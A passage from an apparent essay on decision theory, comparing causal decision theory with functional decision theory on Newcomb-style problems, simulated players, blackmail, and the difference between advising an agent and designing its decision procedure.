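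0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500

dollars, so causal decision theory recommends it. The calculation assumes that the simulated player cares what the real one receives, which Neal thinks natural because she is never sure which of them she is. One of FDT's defenders made a similar point about Schwarz's blackmail victim, who might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

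This agent takes one box because her act may cause the million, so she does not have to count things that depend on her decision-type but are not effects of her act. But her reasoning works only if the simulation is conscious. If the predictor used an unconscious simulation, the player would know she was the real person, and Neal says he would then treat the case like prediction from statistics and take both boxes. For Yudkowsky, consciousness makes no difference, because a program that reliably computes the player's choice depends on the same output whether or not the program is conscious.

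### Advice and design

The two sides might disagree partly because they are answering different questions. An adviser asks which act would be best for a person, given everything she has already seen. A designer asks which decision procedure would do best if an agent had it from the start of the problem. An adviser would tell a player who can see the million to take the $1,000 as well, while a designer would build an agent that leaves the $1,000. Schwarz considers both questions legitimate but thinks the rational choice for the player is the one the adviser would recommend.

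The distinction does not end the dispute, because designers also disagree about what depends on their choice. If the predictor gathered its information before the design work began, a causal designer will build an agent that takes both boxes, just as a causal agent who rewrites herself too late would. A designer who follows FDT will build one that takes only box B.

Gloria's case also raises the adviser's question. She uses the designer's comparison at 8am to decide what to do, and whether she should is a question about how to act. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to connect the two questions with the principle that if adopting a plan was best, then carrying it out is rational. According to Greene, Gauthier later adopted a weaker version, on which you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. On this version, someone who sees the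 million should leave the $1,000, because without that plan she would probably have found the box empty. Schwarz's blackmail victim should pay, because refusing would ruin her, whereas without the plan to refuse she would have lost $1. The weaker principle therefore gives the same answer as Yudkowsky about the visible million and the same answer as Schwarz about blackmail.

Determinative symmetry can help with part of this dispute by explaining why Rachel is not simply unlucky in the way a gum carrier is. The psychologist's deposit depended on what she was going to choose, and she gave that dependence no weight. But the principle describes how an agent deliberates, not how she ought to. To conclude that Rachel chose irrationally, we must add the premise that a rational person counts whatever depends on her decision-type, including things her act does not cause. Irene's wealth supports that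 premise only if we should compare people of different types instead of the acts open to one person, and Rachel denies that we should.

The symmetry doesn't settle what to do when the million is visible either. Gloria works out each type's lottery from the description of the problem, and an agent who applies this method to her whole policy leaves the $1,000. Another agent might first take account of having seen that the box is full. She then believes that her choice doesn't determine what is in it, so she takes the $1,000, as the updateful version of FDT does. Each agent counts everything that she believes her choice determines. To recommend leaving the $1,000, Yudkowsky therefore needs the further rule that an agent should evaluate her choice as though she had not yet looked in the box.
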